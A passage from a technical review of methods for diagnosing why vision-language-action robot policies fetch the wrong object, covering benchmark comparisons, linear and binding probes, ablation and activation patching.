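Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, tried to measure the loss by comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the image-and-text model it was built on. Each simulated scene contained a carrot and several boards with pictures on them. OpenVLA had to put the carrot on the board described in the instruction. Prismatic was shown the opening image and asked whether it saw that board and, if so, whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

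The last column of the table is for a version of OpenVLA trained with an added objective that kept its internal image features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model. All figures are success rates.

| What distinguished the boards | Prismatic, by answering | OpenVLA, by placing the carrot | OpenVLA with the added objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
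| Odd or even numeral | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Arrow direction | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Public-information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |

Kachaev and colleagues conclude that robot training makes a model forget the kinds of picture missing from robot data. They suggest that colour vision survived because colour helps with control and appears throughout those data. This makes the invented agent somewhat less likely to have lost colour vision completely than to have lost finer distinctions of shape.

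But their comparison changes the response as well as the network. They kept the movement simple and placed the carrot where the arm could always grasp it, which limits handling failures. OpenVLA could still distinguish the right board from the others but fail to connect its name with a destination. If each scene had three boards, as the three permitted answers suggest, random placement would succeed a third of the time. OpenVLA scored below that in five of the eight categories. Those scores could mean that it can't distinguish the signs or that it hasn't learned to link them to their names.

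The equal scores for colour don't prove that colour vision is intact either, because an answer and a placement can fail for different reasons. Kachaev and colleagues treat Prismatic's score as an approximate upper limit, yet the modified OpenVLA reached 82% on colour. Prismatic may have recognised some boards but reported their locations wrongly.

They also measured the image features more directly, by training a linear classifier on them to sort photographs into 100 categories. Its accuracy was 79.88% with the features of the released OpenVLA and 77.48% after further fine-tuning on robot tasks. This 2.4-point drop leaves nearly all of the measured category information in place, though they call it substantial. The released model had already been through robot training, so the comparison misses any loss that occurred when Prismatic was trained into OpenVLA.

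Kachaev and colleagues also used questions such as "Do you see a cup?" about photographs of cups, bottles and knives. The activations at the object's name formed separate clusters in Prismatic and overlapping ones in OpenVLA. Because the activations come from the names, separate clusters could just as easily reflect the three words as the three kinds of object. Kachaev and colleagues describe their plots of these activations as illustrative only.

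Freezing the vision encoder during fine-tuning, which might be expected to prevent the damage, instead lowered success to between 1% and 5% in 13 test settings, compared with 23% to 81% after ordinary fine-tuning. So even when an encoder still separates two objects, the rest of the policy may not be able to use that separation.

### Reaching as a form of pointing

The start of a robot's reach can also serve as a pointing response. *From Intention to Execution* (Irving Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored it separately from the grasp in 50 simulated tasks built for the study. (A different Fang, Yu Fang, led the work on LIBERO-CF.) An "intention" counted as correct if the gripper came within a small radius of the right object at any moment in the episode.

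Each cell of the table gives the percentage of episodes in which the policy approached the right object, grasped it and completed the task. One version of π₀ started from the company's released robot policy. The other started from the pretrained backbone and learned only from BridgeDataV2.

| Policy | All tasks | Original scenes | Extra objects | Extra objects and an indirect description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
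| π₀, from the released policy | 84.5 / 54.4 / 30.4 | 99.0 / 77.8 / 47.6 | 82.9 / 61.1 / 25.2 | 38.9 / 17.2 / 10.6 |
| π₀, from the backbone | 89.5 / 66.7 / 48.9 | 100 / 87.2 / 68.1 | 84.7 / 61.8 / 25.2 | 55.0 / 26.9 / 14.7 |
| Magma | 85.4 / 46.5 / 21.6 | 96.5 / 57.6 / 29.2 | 83.6 / 41.2 / 18.3 | 55.6 / 25.8 / 13.1 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 / 41.3 / 21.5 | 100 / 59.4 / 39.6 | 61.8 / 43.1 / 18.7 | 50.8 / 25.0 / 7.5 |

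Irving Fang and colleagues use the term "intention–action gap" for the difference between approaching the right object and completing the task. With extra objects in the scene, both versions of π₀ approached the right object in more than 80% of episodes but completed the task in only about 25%. As in *InstructMove*, the success rate alone would leave out many correct choices.

The near-perfect approach rates in the original scenes are weak evidence that the agent can tell objects apart, because those scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination. An arm that reached for the only thing it could pick up would get a perfect score. The scenes with extra objects are a better test, although a gripper that passes close to the right object on its way to another still counts as correct.

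The hardest scenes contained a wrong object related to the words in the instruction. When an orange lay near a carton of orange juice and the instruction asked for the juice, all the policies often moved the wrong object. In another task, the instruction described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable. The description alone caused few errors, as did adding extra objects when the instruction just said "carrot". When the instruction used the description and the scene included a toy rabbit, the policies disturbed the wrong object much more often, especially the π₀ that started from the released policy.

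An orange looks very different from a carton, so poor vision is an unlikely cause. The researchers attribute the errors to language associations overriding the policy's visual input. The error is misbinding if the word "orange" draws the arm to the fruit. A tester could check this by asking for "the juice carton" in the same scene. If the arm still goes to the fruit, the word "orange" wasn't the cause.

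A policy may fail to approach an object even when it can see it. SpatialVLA always approached the carrot when asked to put it on a plate, but only 21% of the time when asked to put it on a keyboard. The carrot was the same in both tasks, so either the new destination in the instruction or the sight of a keyboard must have disrupted the approach. A tester should ask for the same object in several tasks before blaming perception.

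Irving Fang and colleagues also questioned PaliGemma, the backbone of π₀, and found that it understood the objects and instructions reasonably well. Their test doesn't show whether π₀ could still answer such questions after robot training. Magma would be a good policy to question directly, because its training combined robot data with questions about images.

### Tuning on a few corrected examples

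When none of the agent's existing responses separates the objects, the tester can try to teach it one that does and see how quickly it learns. This follows Shah and colleagues, who provisionally count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning can be a change of prompt or a little fine-tuning.

Changing the prompt is the safer method because it doesn't change the weights. If the invented agent fetches the blue block when asked for "the red one" but reliably chooses the red object when asked for "the crimson one" in counterbalanced scenes, it can already distinguish the two colors, and the fault is in how it links the word "red" to a color.

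For fine-tuning, the tester would collect a few demonstrations in which "red" leads to a red ball and "blue" to a blue block. Yu Fang and colleagues tried something similar on a real robot, training π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of the usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Alternative task | No demonstrations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
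| Pick up the left cup | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Pick up the right cup | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Put the cup on the plate | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Overall, successes rose from 3 in 40 trials to 22 in 40. Two demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the policy everything it needed to find a basket and put a cup in it, so it probably had most of that ability already. The results for the left and right cups are less clear. The experiment also mixed the alternatives into the original fine-tuning, so it didn't test how quickly a trained policy can unlearn a habit, and it had no comparison with learning from scratch.

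That comparison wouldn't show whether the invented agent could already tell red from blue anyway. A network with random weights has to learn to move the arm, find objects and grip them, as well as to distinguish the colours. The invented agent has to learn at most the colour distinction, so it would easily beat the untrained network even if it had never made that distinction before. The corrected examples might also teach it the distinction they were meant to reveal.

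A fairer comparison is with a twin that received the same training on greyscale images, with shades chosen so that brightness didn't reveal the colour. The tester gives both agents the same corrected examples in colour. If the original agent needs 5 examples and the twin needs 200, the original probably had a usable colour signal already. If both need about 200, the tuning probably created the signal. Colour images would be new to the twin, which could slow its learning for other reasons, so a small difference would be weak evidence that the original already had the signal.

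The corrected examples need the same counterbalancing as the test scenes, or the agent may learn that "red" means "left". The tester should also tune the agent on some objects and test it on others, because it can easily memorise a few demonstrations.

If tuning fails, the cause may lie outside the network, since more examples can't restore a colour difference that the camera or the downscaling has erased. But tuning can also fail because the run was too short or the learning rate was unsuitable, so the tester should check that the same procedure can teach the agent a distinction it is known to see.

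Freezing the layers that process the image makes a successful result easier to interpret, because the layers that still learn can use a colour difference only if the frozen ones pass it on. The fewer layers are free to learn, the less the tuning can add, and a linear probe is the extreme case.

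## Training probes for the object, the word and the link between them

Linear probes can help show what the invented agent's activations encode when it hears "red" and fetches the blue block, which its choices alone leave open. The activations may still separate red from blue, contain the word, and even mark where the red ball is. Each possibility needs its own label, and a good score on one label is little evidence about the others.

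### Four labels

Scene A has a red ball on the left and a blue block on the right, and scene B has the same objects on opposite sides. The table shows four possible labels for an agent that uses "red" for blocks and "blue" for balls.

| Scene and instruction | Colour of the object on the left | Instructed word | Side of the requested object | Side the agent reaches for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "red" | red | red | left | right |
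| A, "blue" | red | blue | right | left |
| B, "red" | blue | red | right | left |
| B, "blue" | blue | blue | left | right |

The side of the requested object depends on both the instruction and where the objects are, so a probe for it is a binding probe. The colour doesn't depend on the instruction, nor does the word change when the objects move. The last column records what the agent did.

In these two scenes, the last two columns are always opposite. A linear probe can reverse the sign of its weights, so a probe for the requested side could score perfectly by reading the planned movement. In scenes C and D, which have a red block and a blue ball, the agent chooses correctly and the two columns agree. The columns therefore agree in half of the four scenes, and the planned movement no longer predicts the requested side. If the agent always obeyed, the two labels would match in every scene,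 so no choice of scenes could separate them.

The label for which object the agent took should come from the first object it touched or lifted. Grant and colleagues instead compared the final position of π₀.₅'s hand under different object names, and found no significant difference on three LIBERO suites. But successful trials all end at the basket in LIBERO-Object and at the plate in LIBERO-Spatial, so the hand would finish in about the same place whichever object it had carried. LIBERO-Goal tasks end in different places, so this doesn't explain the null result there, which is as puzzling as the paper's other figures for π₀.₅.

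The label also determines which tokens the probe should read. For an object's colour, these are the image tokens that cover the object. The word is easiest to find in the instruction tokens, and finding it in the image or action tokens would show that information from the instruction has reached them. The requested side can appear only in tokens that combine information from the words and the image. In π₀.₅, the tokens of the object's name are a good candidate, because Zhang and colleagues found that their attention follows a moved object even though the arm mostly doesn't. In a network whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, image tokens that precede the instruction can't contain the word, so a binding probe on them must fail.

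The late layers of the action tokens are the natural place to probe for the object the agent is about to take. The tester should read them before the arm moves, because later images show where the arm is heading.

Investigators usually fit a separate probe to each layer because they don't know in advance which one holds the information. Reporting only the best of 30 layers exaggerates the probe's accuracy, unless they pick the layer using one set of trials and measure accuracy on another.

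### Fitting and scoring a probe

Jiang and colleagues fitted their probes by ridge regression. Let each row of the matrix $X$ be the activation vector from one trial. The same row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column for the correct label and zeros elsewhere. The probe's weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are those that minimise

$$\|XW + \mathbf{1}b^\top - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2.$$

The first term adds up the squared differences between the probe's scores and the labels. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training trials. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out trials it gets right.

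Jiang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 10 by five-fold cross-validation, separately for each layer and label. They divided the training trials into five parts, fitted the probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

Plain accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common, because a probe can do well by always giving the common answer. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracies for each label. If the label is a number, such as a position in centimetres, the usual measure is

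$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_n$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

### Probes for objects

Researchers were using object probes on simulated agents before most current robot policies existed. In *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents*, Singh, Salvador and colleagues (2022) studied ObjectNav, a task in which an agent must find an object of a named category in an unfamiliar house. Their agents kept a running memory in a vector of activations. For each category, one linear probe on that vector predicted whether an object of that category was currently visible, and another predicted whether the agent had seen one earlier in the episode.

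One study compared an agent trained only by rewards with one also trained to match its memory to a graph of the objects it had seen. The probes did better on the second agent for almost every category. That agent also found its target in 70.8% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for the first. Part of the probes' improvement is expected, because the extra training taught the agent to store the information that the probes were trained to decode.

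A third agent had to predict at every step which objects were visible. It found its target in 54.8% of episodes, less often than the agent trained on rewards alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that this training signal was weak because most objects are out of view at any moment. Even so, training an agent to report what it sees evidently doesn't always make it better at finding what it was asked for.

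*OpenVLA*'s policy was an early target for the same method. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes linear probes on all 33 of its hidden layers, with labels for object states and actions, such as whether the robot has grasped something. These labels suit the probes' purpose, which was to feed the decoded states to a symbolic control program that monitors the robot. When a robot fetches the wrong object, they can help rule out a failure of perception, but they do not depend on which object the robot was told to fetch.

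Linear probes seem to work better on some policies than on others. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) reports that features relevant to action are hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA but easy to recover in π₀.₅. Grant and colleagues found task-relevant information linearly decodable in every policy they tested, including OpenVLA-OFT. The two studies used different labels and different versions of OpenVLA, so both findings may be right. A failed linear probe on OpenVLA is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

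*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to a binding probe. It studies MolmoBot, a VLA tested in simulated houses. The researchers moved the target object to many places on a work surface and fitted a ridge probe to predict its three coordinates. On houses held out from fitting, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.75 at layer 21, with an error smaller than the gripper's width.

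The target is the requested object, so its position could be an example of the third label. But if the object that moves is always the target, a probe can succeed by locating that object without using the word. Naming a second object in the same scenes would show whether the probe uses the word. If it does, its output should change to the second object's position even though the image is the same.

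### A probe for the word

Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. They probed π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, two of the policies that had mostly failed their instruction swaps. They used ten simulated LIBERO-Object scenes and six real scenes, each with six possible targets, which gave 60 simulated conditions and 36 real ones.

For each condition and layer, they averaged the activations of the instruction tokens:

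$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} h_i,$$

where $T$ is the set of instruction tokens. One probe predicted the target named in the instruction and another predicted the scene. On held-out conditions, the target probe was essentially perfect and the scene probe nearly so. This was true in simulation and on the real robot, both before and after fine-tuning.

The target probe predicts the noun in the instruction, which is the only part that varies. In the simulated set, the average over the instruction tokens before the first layer can therefore take only ten values, one for each noun. A linear probe can tell those ten vectors apart without an image, a robot or a trained policy. The near-perfect scores in later layers rule out the loss of the word during processing, but they don't show that the network has linked "ketchup" to the ketchup bottle.

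Jiang and colleagues write that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the policy uses the information, or that it has correctly connected the named target to the image. Their caution is supported by the scores before fine-tuning, which were just as high even though the networks had not yet learned these tasks.

Each noun appears in six of the ten simulated scenes, so the noun alone would identify the scene only one time in six. The scene probe's nearly perfect accuracy therefore means that information from the image has reached the instruction tokens. The same averaged vector contains both the word and the scene, but this doesn't show whether the network has combined them.

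### Why the link needs its own probe

Suppose a table always holds a red and a blue object. Let $w = +1$ when the instruction is "red" and $-1$ when it is "blue". Let $s = +1$ when the red object is on the left and $-1$ when it is on the right. Writing $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right, the side of the requested object is

$$y = ws.$$

Changing either the word or the arrangement flips the answer, and changing both restores it. This pattern is known as an exclusive-or.

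Now suppose the network carries both facts but never combines them. Its activation vector is then a sum of separate contributions,

$$h = h_0 + w\,u + s\,v,$$

where $u$ is the direction for the word and $v$ the direction for the arrangement. Any linear readout of $h$ gives a score of the form

$$f(w,s) = c + \alpha w + \beta s.$$

To get all four cases right, the score must be positive for $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and negative for the other two. But

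$$f(+1,+1) + f(-1,-1) = 2c = f(+1,-1) + f(-1,+1).$$

The left-hand sum would have to be positive and the right-hand sum negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A linear readout can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. If all four cases are equally common, ridge regression does no better than guessing, because $ws$ is uncorrelated with both $w$ and $s$, so the best weights are zero.

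A probe for the word and a probe for the arrangement would both reach perfect accuracy on the same activations. Jiang and colleagues' two probes could therefore have got the same scores on a network that doesn't link the word to the object.

A network that combines the two facts has a further contribution, $ws\,z$, along some direction $z$, and a linear probe can read the requested side from that direction. Success on a balanced binding label is therefore evidence that the network combines the two facts, which success on the two separate labels can't show.

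A nonlinear probe spoils this argument because it can do the combining itself. A single unit of the kind found in most neural networks, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, is enough:

$$\max(0,\, w+s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + w + s + ws).$$

The product $ws$ appears on the right-hand side. A probe containing this unit can compute the requested side from a network that stores only the word and the arrangement.

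The same formula shows why linear probes can mislead. If a unit in the network receives both the word and the arrangement, its output contains a small $ws$ term, even if its weights are random. A linear probe can therefore decode the requested side from an untrained network, which has not learned what any word means.

In another analysis, Jiang and colleagues broke the instruction-token activations of π₀.₅ into 12 components and measured how much of each the scene and the noun explained. After fine-tuning, the scene explained more and the noun less in all 12, at every layer they analysed from the second onward. Their statistical model included separate effects for the scene and the noun but no interaction between them. Any trace of a link between the object and the word would therefore be in the unexplained remainder, mixed with every other interaction, so this analysis can't detect a link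 either.

Their 60 conditions, though few for this purpose, could still yield a first binding probe if the label were the named object's position in the scene instead of its name. The objects would have to change places between scenes so that the noun alone didn't predict the position. Probing only the name's tokens might also help, since averaging over the whole sentence dilutes information found only in those tokens.

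### A probe for the link

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, built a binding probe for world-action models. They used 256 simulated scenes, nearly all with two candidate objects, and gave each scene one instruction per candidate, 515 in total. The camera image was identical for every instruction in a scene, so any difference in the activations within that scene had to come from the words.

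The network divides the main camera image into 80 patches. For each patch that shows a candidate object, the probe had to predict whether that object was the requested one. Changing the instruction swaps the labels of the two objects without changing the image.

Ji and colleagues left out the patches that show only background and averaged the probe's accuracy on the requested object with its accuracy on the other candidate, so that guessing scores 50%. An average image has about 7 patches on the requested object, 7 on the other candidate and 66 on the background, so a probe that always predicted "not the target" would be right on about 91% of all patches without using the instruction.

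The probe was applied to a model that mostly ignored instructions and to a copy fine-tuned on scenes where different instructions called for different actions. In the world-action model OpenWAM, this fine-tuning raised success on new scenes from 11.05% to 47.76%. The probe's accuracy, averaged over 30 layers and nine places within each, was 51.5% for the original model and 77.5% for the fine-tuned copy.

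The exclusive-or argument applies here too, with the object in the patch replacing the arrangement. If the activations only added an effect of the patch to an effect of the instruction, no linear probe could exceed 75% in a scene with two objects. The fine-tuned copy's average is above that limit, so at least some layers must exceed it. Accidental mixing is unlikely to explain this, since the original model has the same architecture and scored close to chance.

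The 51.5% is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' near-perfect accuracy because the two probes used different labels and different models. A model can preserve the noun perfectly while barely encoding which object the noun refers to.

The fine-tuning also gave the copy more experience with these objects and camera views, which could have made its activations easier to read. A fairer comparison would be against a second copy trained on the same scenes for just as long, but with only one instruction per scene.

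A score near chance doesn't prove that the original has no link. The average covers 270 readings, including some from early layers where the words have had little influence, and it can hide a few good ones. The link may also be present but faint. For a scene with objects A and B, Ji and colleagues subtract the activations on B from those on A, once under each instruction. Half the difference between the two results, $I$, is the part that reverses with the instruction. Half their sum, $U$, is the part that stays the same, such as the difference in appearance. A readout $q$ that picks the right object both times must satisfy

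$$q^\top(U+I) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q^\top(U-I) < 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q^\top I > |q^\top U|.$$

In a version of OpenWAM that mostly ignored its instructions, the average $I$ at layer 8 had length 3.4 and the average $U$ had length 26.1. A shared probe needs a direction in which $I$ outweighs $U$ across scenes, so it can easily fail even when the network responds to the word at the right object.

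Instructions with higher probe accuracy also tended to have higher success rates, but Ji and colleagues say this doesn't establish a causal connection. A large, distinctive object, for instance, might be easier both for the probe to identify and for the robot to pick up.

### Controls for a binding probe

Jiang and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022) on this subject. Both are about language models, but their advice carries over to robot policies. Belinkov stresses that a network need not use the information a probe can decode from it. Hewitt and Liang propose a control task in which each word gets an arbitrary label, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is how much more accurate it is on the real task than on the control task.

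Applying the control to Jiang and colleagues' target probe shows that the probe only measures whether the nouns can be told apart. If the investigator shuffled the names, so that "milk" was labelled "butter" and "ketchup" was labelled "milk", the probe would do exactly as well as before, so its selectivity is zero.

To check a binding probe, the investigator can assign the labels "left" and "right" to trials at random, refit the probe and test it on new scenes. Accuracy should fall to 50%. If it stays higher, information has leaked between the training and test trials, perhaps because both sets contain neighbouring frames from the same episode.

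The training and test sets should not share scenes. Frames from one episode look almost the same, so a probe can memorise the answer for a scene in training and repeat it at test time. A study of MolmoBot held out entire houses for this reason.

It also seems sensible to hold out pairs of word and scene, but this can backfire in a small design. Suppose the investigator trains the probe on three of the four combinations of word and arrangement and tests it on the last, $(-1,-1)$, where the right answer is $+1$. If the word and the arrangement are only added together, a probe that fits the first three perfectly must give the fourth a score of

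$$f(+1,-1) + f(-1,+1) - f(+1,+1) = -1 - 1 - 1 = -3.$$

The answer is wrong every time. Even if the network does contain the link, with $u$, $v$ and $z$ at right angles and equally long, a lightly penalised ridge probe gives a score of $-\tfrac13$, which is also wrong. Three combinations don't contain enough information to determine which direction the probe should use. The training set should include all four combinations, and the test should use new scenes. With ten objects in many arrangements, holding out individual pairs is safer, because each noun and each scene still appears in many other pairs.

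Baselines that use only the inputs show whether the experimental design alone makes the requested side predictable. The investigator replaces the activations with a code for the word, then with a code for the arrangement, and then with the two codes concatenated. None of these should beat chance. They would in LIBERO-Object's training tasks, where each target has its own fixed place, so the noun predicts the position perfectly. A position probe would then also succeed on a policy with an instruction shortcut, so the scenes have to include moved objects.

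The number of trials matters because activation vectors are long. Those in Ji and colleagues' model have 3,072 entries. With more entries than trials, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so high accuracy on the training trials isn't evidence that the activations encode the label. Held-out trials give a meaningful estimate of accuracy, but an imprecise one when there are few of them. Holding out a fifth of 60 conditions leaves only 12 test trials, and getting all 12 right is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 78%.

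Ji and colleagues had roughly 7,200 labelled patches, more than twice the number of entries. But patches on the same object closely resemble each other, so the number of scenes, 256, is a better guide to how much independent evidence they had.

The last control is a network of the same design with random weights. The investigator runs the same images and instructions through it and fits the same probe. Any accuracy above chance shows how much accidental mixing contributes to the probe's result. The pretrained backbone is a useful second comparison because it shows whether the link existed before robot training began.

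### Comparing the decoded state with the action

A probe is more useful when the investigator compares its output with the agent's action in the same trial. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received the whole grid of a small maze as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. When it made a bad move, the researchers wanted to know whether it had pursued the goal badly or had acted sensibly on a mistaken representation of the grid.

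To reconstruct that picture, Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell. The probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. In 11-by-11 grids, a small nonlinear network classified 75.7% of cells correctly, and a linear probe 39.1%. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

A simpler explanation may follow from the exclusive-or argument. A linear probe adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so the activations can only raise or lower the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell of a grid. The probe therefore has almost no way to mark one cell in one grid and a different cell in the next, however the model encodes them. A fair linear test would fit separate weights for each cell. The nonlinear probe doesn't need separate weights because it can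 combine activations and coordinates itself.

The decoded grids were blurred, with several cells around the goal marked as the goal, but the probe's single best prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position. Arghal and colleagues used these best predictions to work out which moves would have been optimal if the decoded grid had been the real one. The table groups the results by wall density, from nearly open grids to mazes without loops.

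| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded grid | Bad moves that were optimal on the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

They conclude that a substantial share of the bad moves came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. But the last column needs a baseline, because a bad move can be optimal on the decoded grid by chance. Two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal in an open area, and only one does in a maze without loops, so a decoded grid unrelated to the agent's choice would account for roughly a quarter to a half of the bad moves. The figures for the two most open kinds of grid are well above that range, but those for the denser grids are much less impressive.

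At most densities, the true grid also predicts the moves better than the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because a single best guess discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded grids accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But each extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, so some of that increase is automatic.

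They also checked whether a probe was solving the maze itself instead of reading the moves from the model's activations. They trained decoders with one, two and four layers to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, expecting a larger decoder to do better if it was solving the maze. Given the activations from just after the model's written reasoning, the two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, better than the four-layer one. This is some evidence that the decoders weren't solving the maze, but it's not conclusive, because a larger decoder trained on 3,000 runs may have overfitted.

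For the invented agent, the comparison needs two binding probes on the same activations. When the agent hears "red", the first probe must predict the side of the red object and the second the side of the block. When it hears "blue", the first must predict the side of the blue object and the second the side of the ball. The two labels agree in scenes C and D and are opposite in A and B, so a probe that predicts one label correctly in all four scenes gets the other wrong in A and B.

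If the agent has misbound the words, the shape probe should succeed and the colour probe should stay near chance. The shape probe's success adds little evidence, because its label is also the side the arm reaches for. It would be more revealing if the colour probe succeeded on new scenes and passed the controls while the arm kept going to the block. The network would then contain the correct link, and the tester would have to find out why it doesn't guide the arm.

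## Intervening to see whether the decoded information guides action

A probe can recover the correct link from a network even when the arm goes to the wrong object, because each stage of the network passes on only part of what it receives. In the binding probe's notation, the link adds $ws\,z$ to the activations. If the next stage multiplies the activations by a matrix $M$ and $Mz = 0$, that stage removes the link, even if a probe could easily read it beforehand. The link may also be in tokens that the action tokens barely attend to. Or it may reach the action tokens but have less effect than another influence, such as a memory of where the object used to stand.

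To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to change the activations and see whether the arm goes to a different object. The table gives the expected results for a policy that usually sends the arm to the wrong object.

| Intervention | Link absent | Link present but unused | Link used but outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the link's direction from the activations | No change | No change | Correct choices become rarer |
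| Patch in activations from a run in which the arm went elsewhere | No change | No change | The arm shifts toward the other run's destination |
| Block the route that carries the link | No change | No change | Correct choices become rarer |
| Block the rival route | No more correct choices than chance | No more correct choices than chance | Correct choices become more frequent |

The first two explanations predict the same behaviour, so the investigator needs a probe to tell an absent link from an unused one. The last column applies only if the policy sometimes chooses correctly. If it never does, removing the link can't lower the rate of correct choices, so the investigator has to weaken the rival first or look for smaller changes in the arm's path.

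### Removing the direction that a probe found

Let $q$ be a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $\bar h$ the average activation vector. Removing the probe's direction gives

$$h' = h - \big(q^\top(h-\bar h)\big)\,q.$$

The same probe now returns the same score in every trial. A second probe may still succeed, because $q$ rarely points exactly along $z$, and the remainder $z-(q^\top z)q$ stays in the activations. If the four combinations of word and arrangement are equally common, the investigator can estimate $z$ directly:

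$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{w,s} ws\,h(w,s) = z.$$

The separate contributions of the word and the arrangement cancel in this average. Removing the direction of $z$ then prevents a linear probe from decoding $z$.

If removing the link doesn't change the choice, the network may still use the link, because the word and the arrangement are still in the activations and the next layer can combine them again. The investigator should therefore remove the link from the later layers as well, and use fresh probes to check that the link is gone and that the word and the arrangement remain. A changed choice also needs a control, since any large alteration to the activations may disturb the arm. A good control is removing another direction along which the activations vary about as much.

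Grant and colleagues fitted ridge probes to each component of the action, then removed the probes' directions and checked whether the predictive information had disappeared. This check confirms only that the removal worked. To find out whether the policy uses the information, the investigator has to let the policy act on the altered activations.

### Patching activations from another run

Activation patching replaces activations in one run, the recipient, with those from another, the donor. To be informative, it needs a donor run in which the arm went somewhere different than in the recipient run. If the hypothetical agent takes the blue block under both instructions, it will still take the blue block even when every activation is copied from one run to the other.

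In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) patched π₀.₅, MolmoBot and a similar policy called MolmoAct2. They took 13 pairs of household objects, swapped the left and right objects in each pair, and asked for each object in both arrangements. They used three kinds of donor to work out what information a patch carries.

Suppose the recipient sees a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and the instruction specifies the red one. Without a patch, its arm goes left. The table shows where the arm should go after a patch that carries only one kind of information.

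| Donor run | Patch carries the arrangement | Patch carries the word | Patch carries the requested object's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups exchanged, told "blue" | right | right | left |
| Same cups, told "blue" | left | right | right |
| Cups exchanged, told "red" | right | left | right |

In the first row, both runs reach left, so a patch that carries only a location has no effect. The second row is an instruction swap, and the third is a relocation test.

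To score a patch, Swann and colleagues compared three predicted paths of the hand: $\tau_o$ without the patch, $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ with it, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ when the recipient's instruction names the other object:

$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_o,\ \tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\rangle}{\|\tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\|^2}.$$

A score of 0 means no movement toward the other path, and 1 means the patch moved the arm all the way there.

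In the early layers of all three policies, patching the noun changed which object the arm went for, and patching the image tokens had an effect like rearranging the objects. In later layers, patching the text tokens moved the arm to the requested object's location in the donor's scene. This happened even when donor and recipient had the same instruction, so those text tokens must have contained information from the image.

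When the instruction changed and the image stayed the same, the effect of patching image tokens differed between policies. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, patching had no effect, as expected when there is no link from the instruction to the image tokens, which come before it and can't attend to it. In π₀.₅, image tokens can attend to the instruction, and patching them in the middle layers redirected the arm. These tokens therefore carry information that depends on the instruction, and the policy uses it.

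But the score compares the policy with its own behaviour under the other instruction, and that behaviour could be wrong. If a policy always fetched the blue cup when told "red" and the red cup when told "blue", its patches would produce the same pattern of zeros and ones as a correct policy's. So the experiment shows where the network combines word and scene, but not whether it combines them correctly. An instruction shortcut is easier to rule out, because a policy that sends the arm to a remembered place behaves the same way after the cups change places, so the relocation donor would have no effect.

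### Blocking a route in π₀.₅

An investigator can also block attention between chosen groups of tokens. The usual method adds a term $M_{ij}$ to the attention score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ before the softmax. Setting $M_{ij}=-\infty$ for each blocked pair makes token $i$'s attention weight on token $j$ zero, so token $i$ gets no information directly from token $j$. All other pairs get $M_{ij}=0$.

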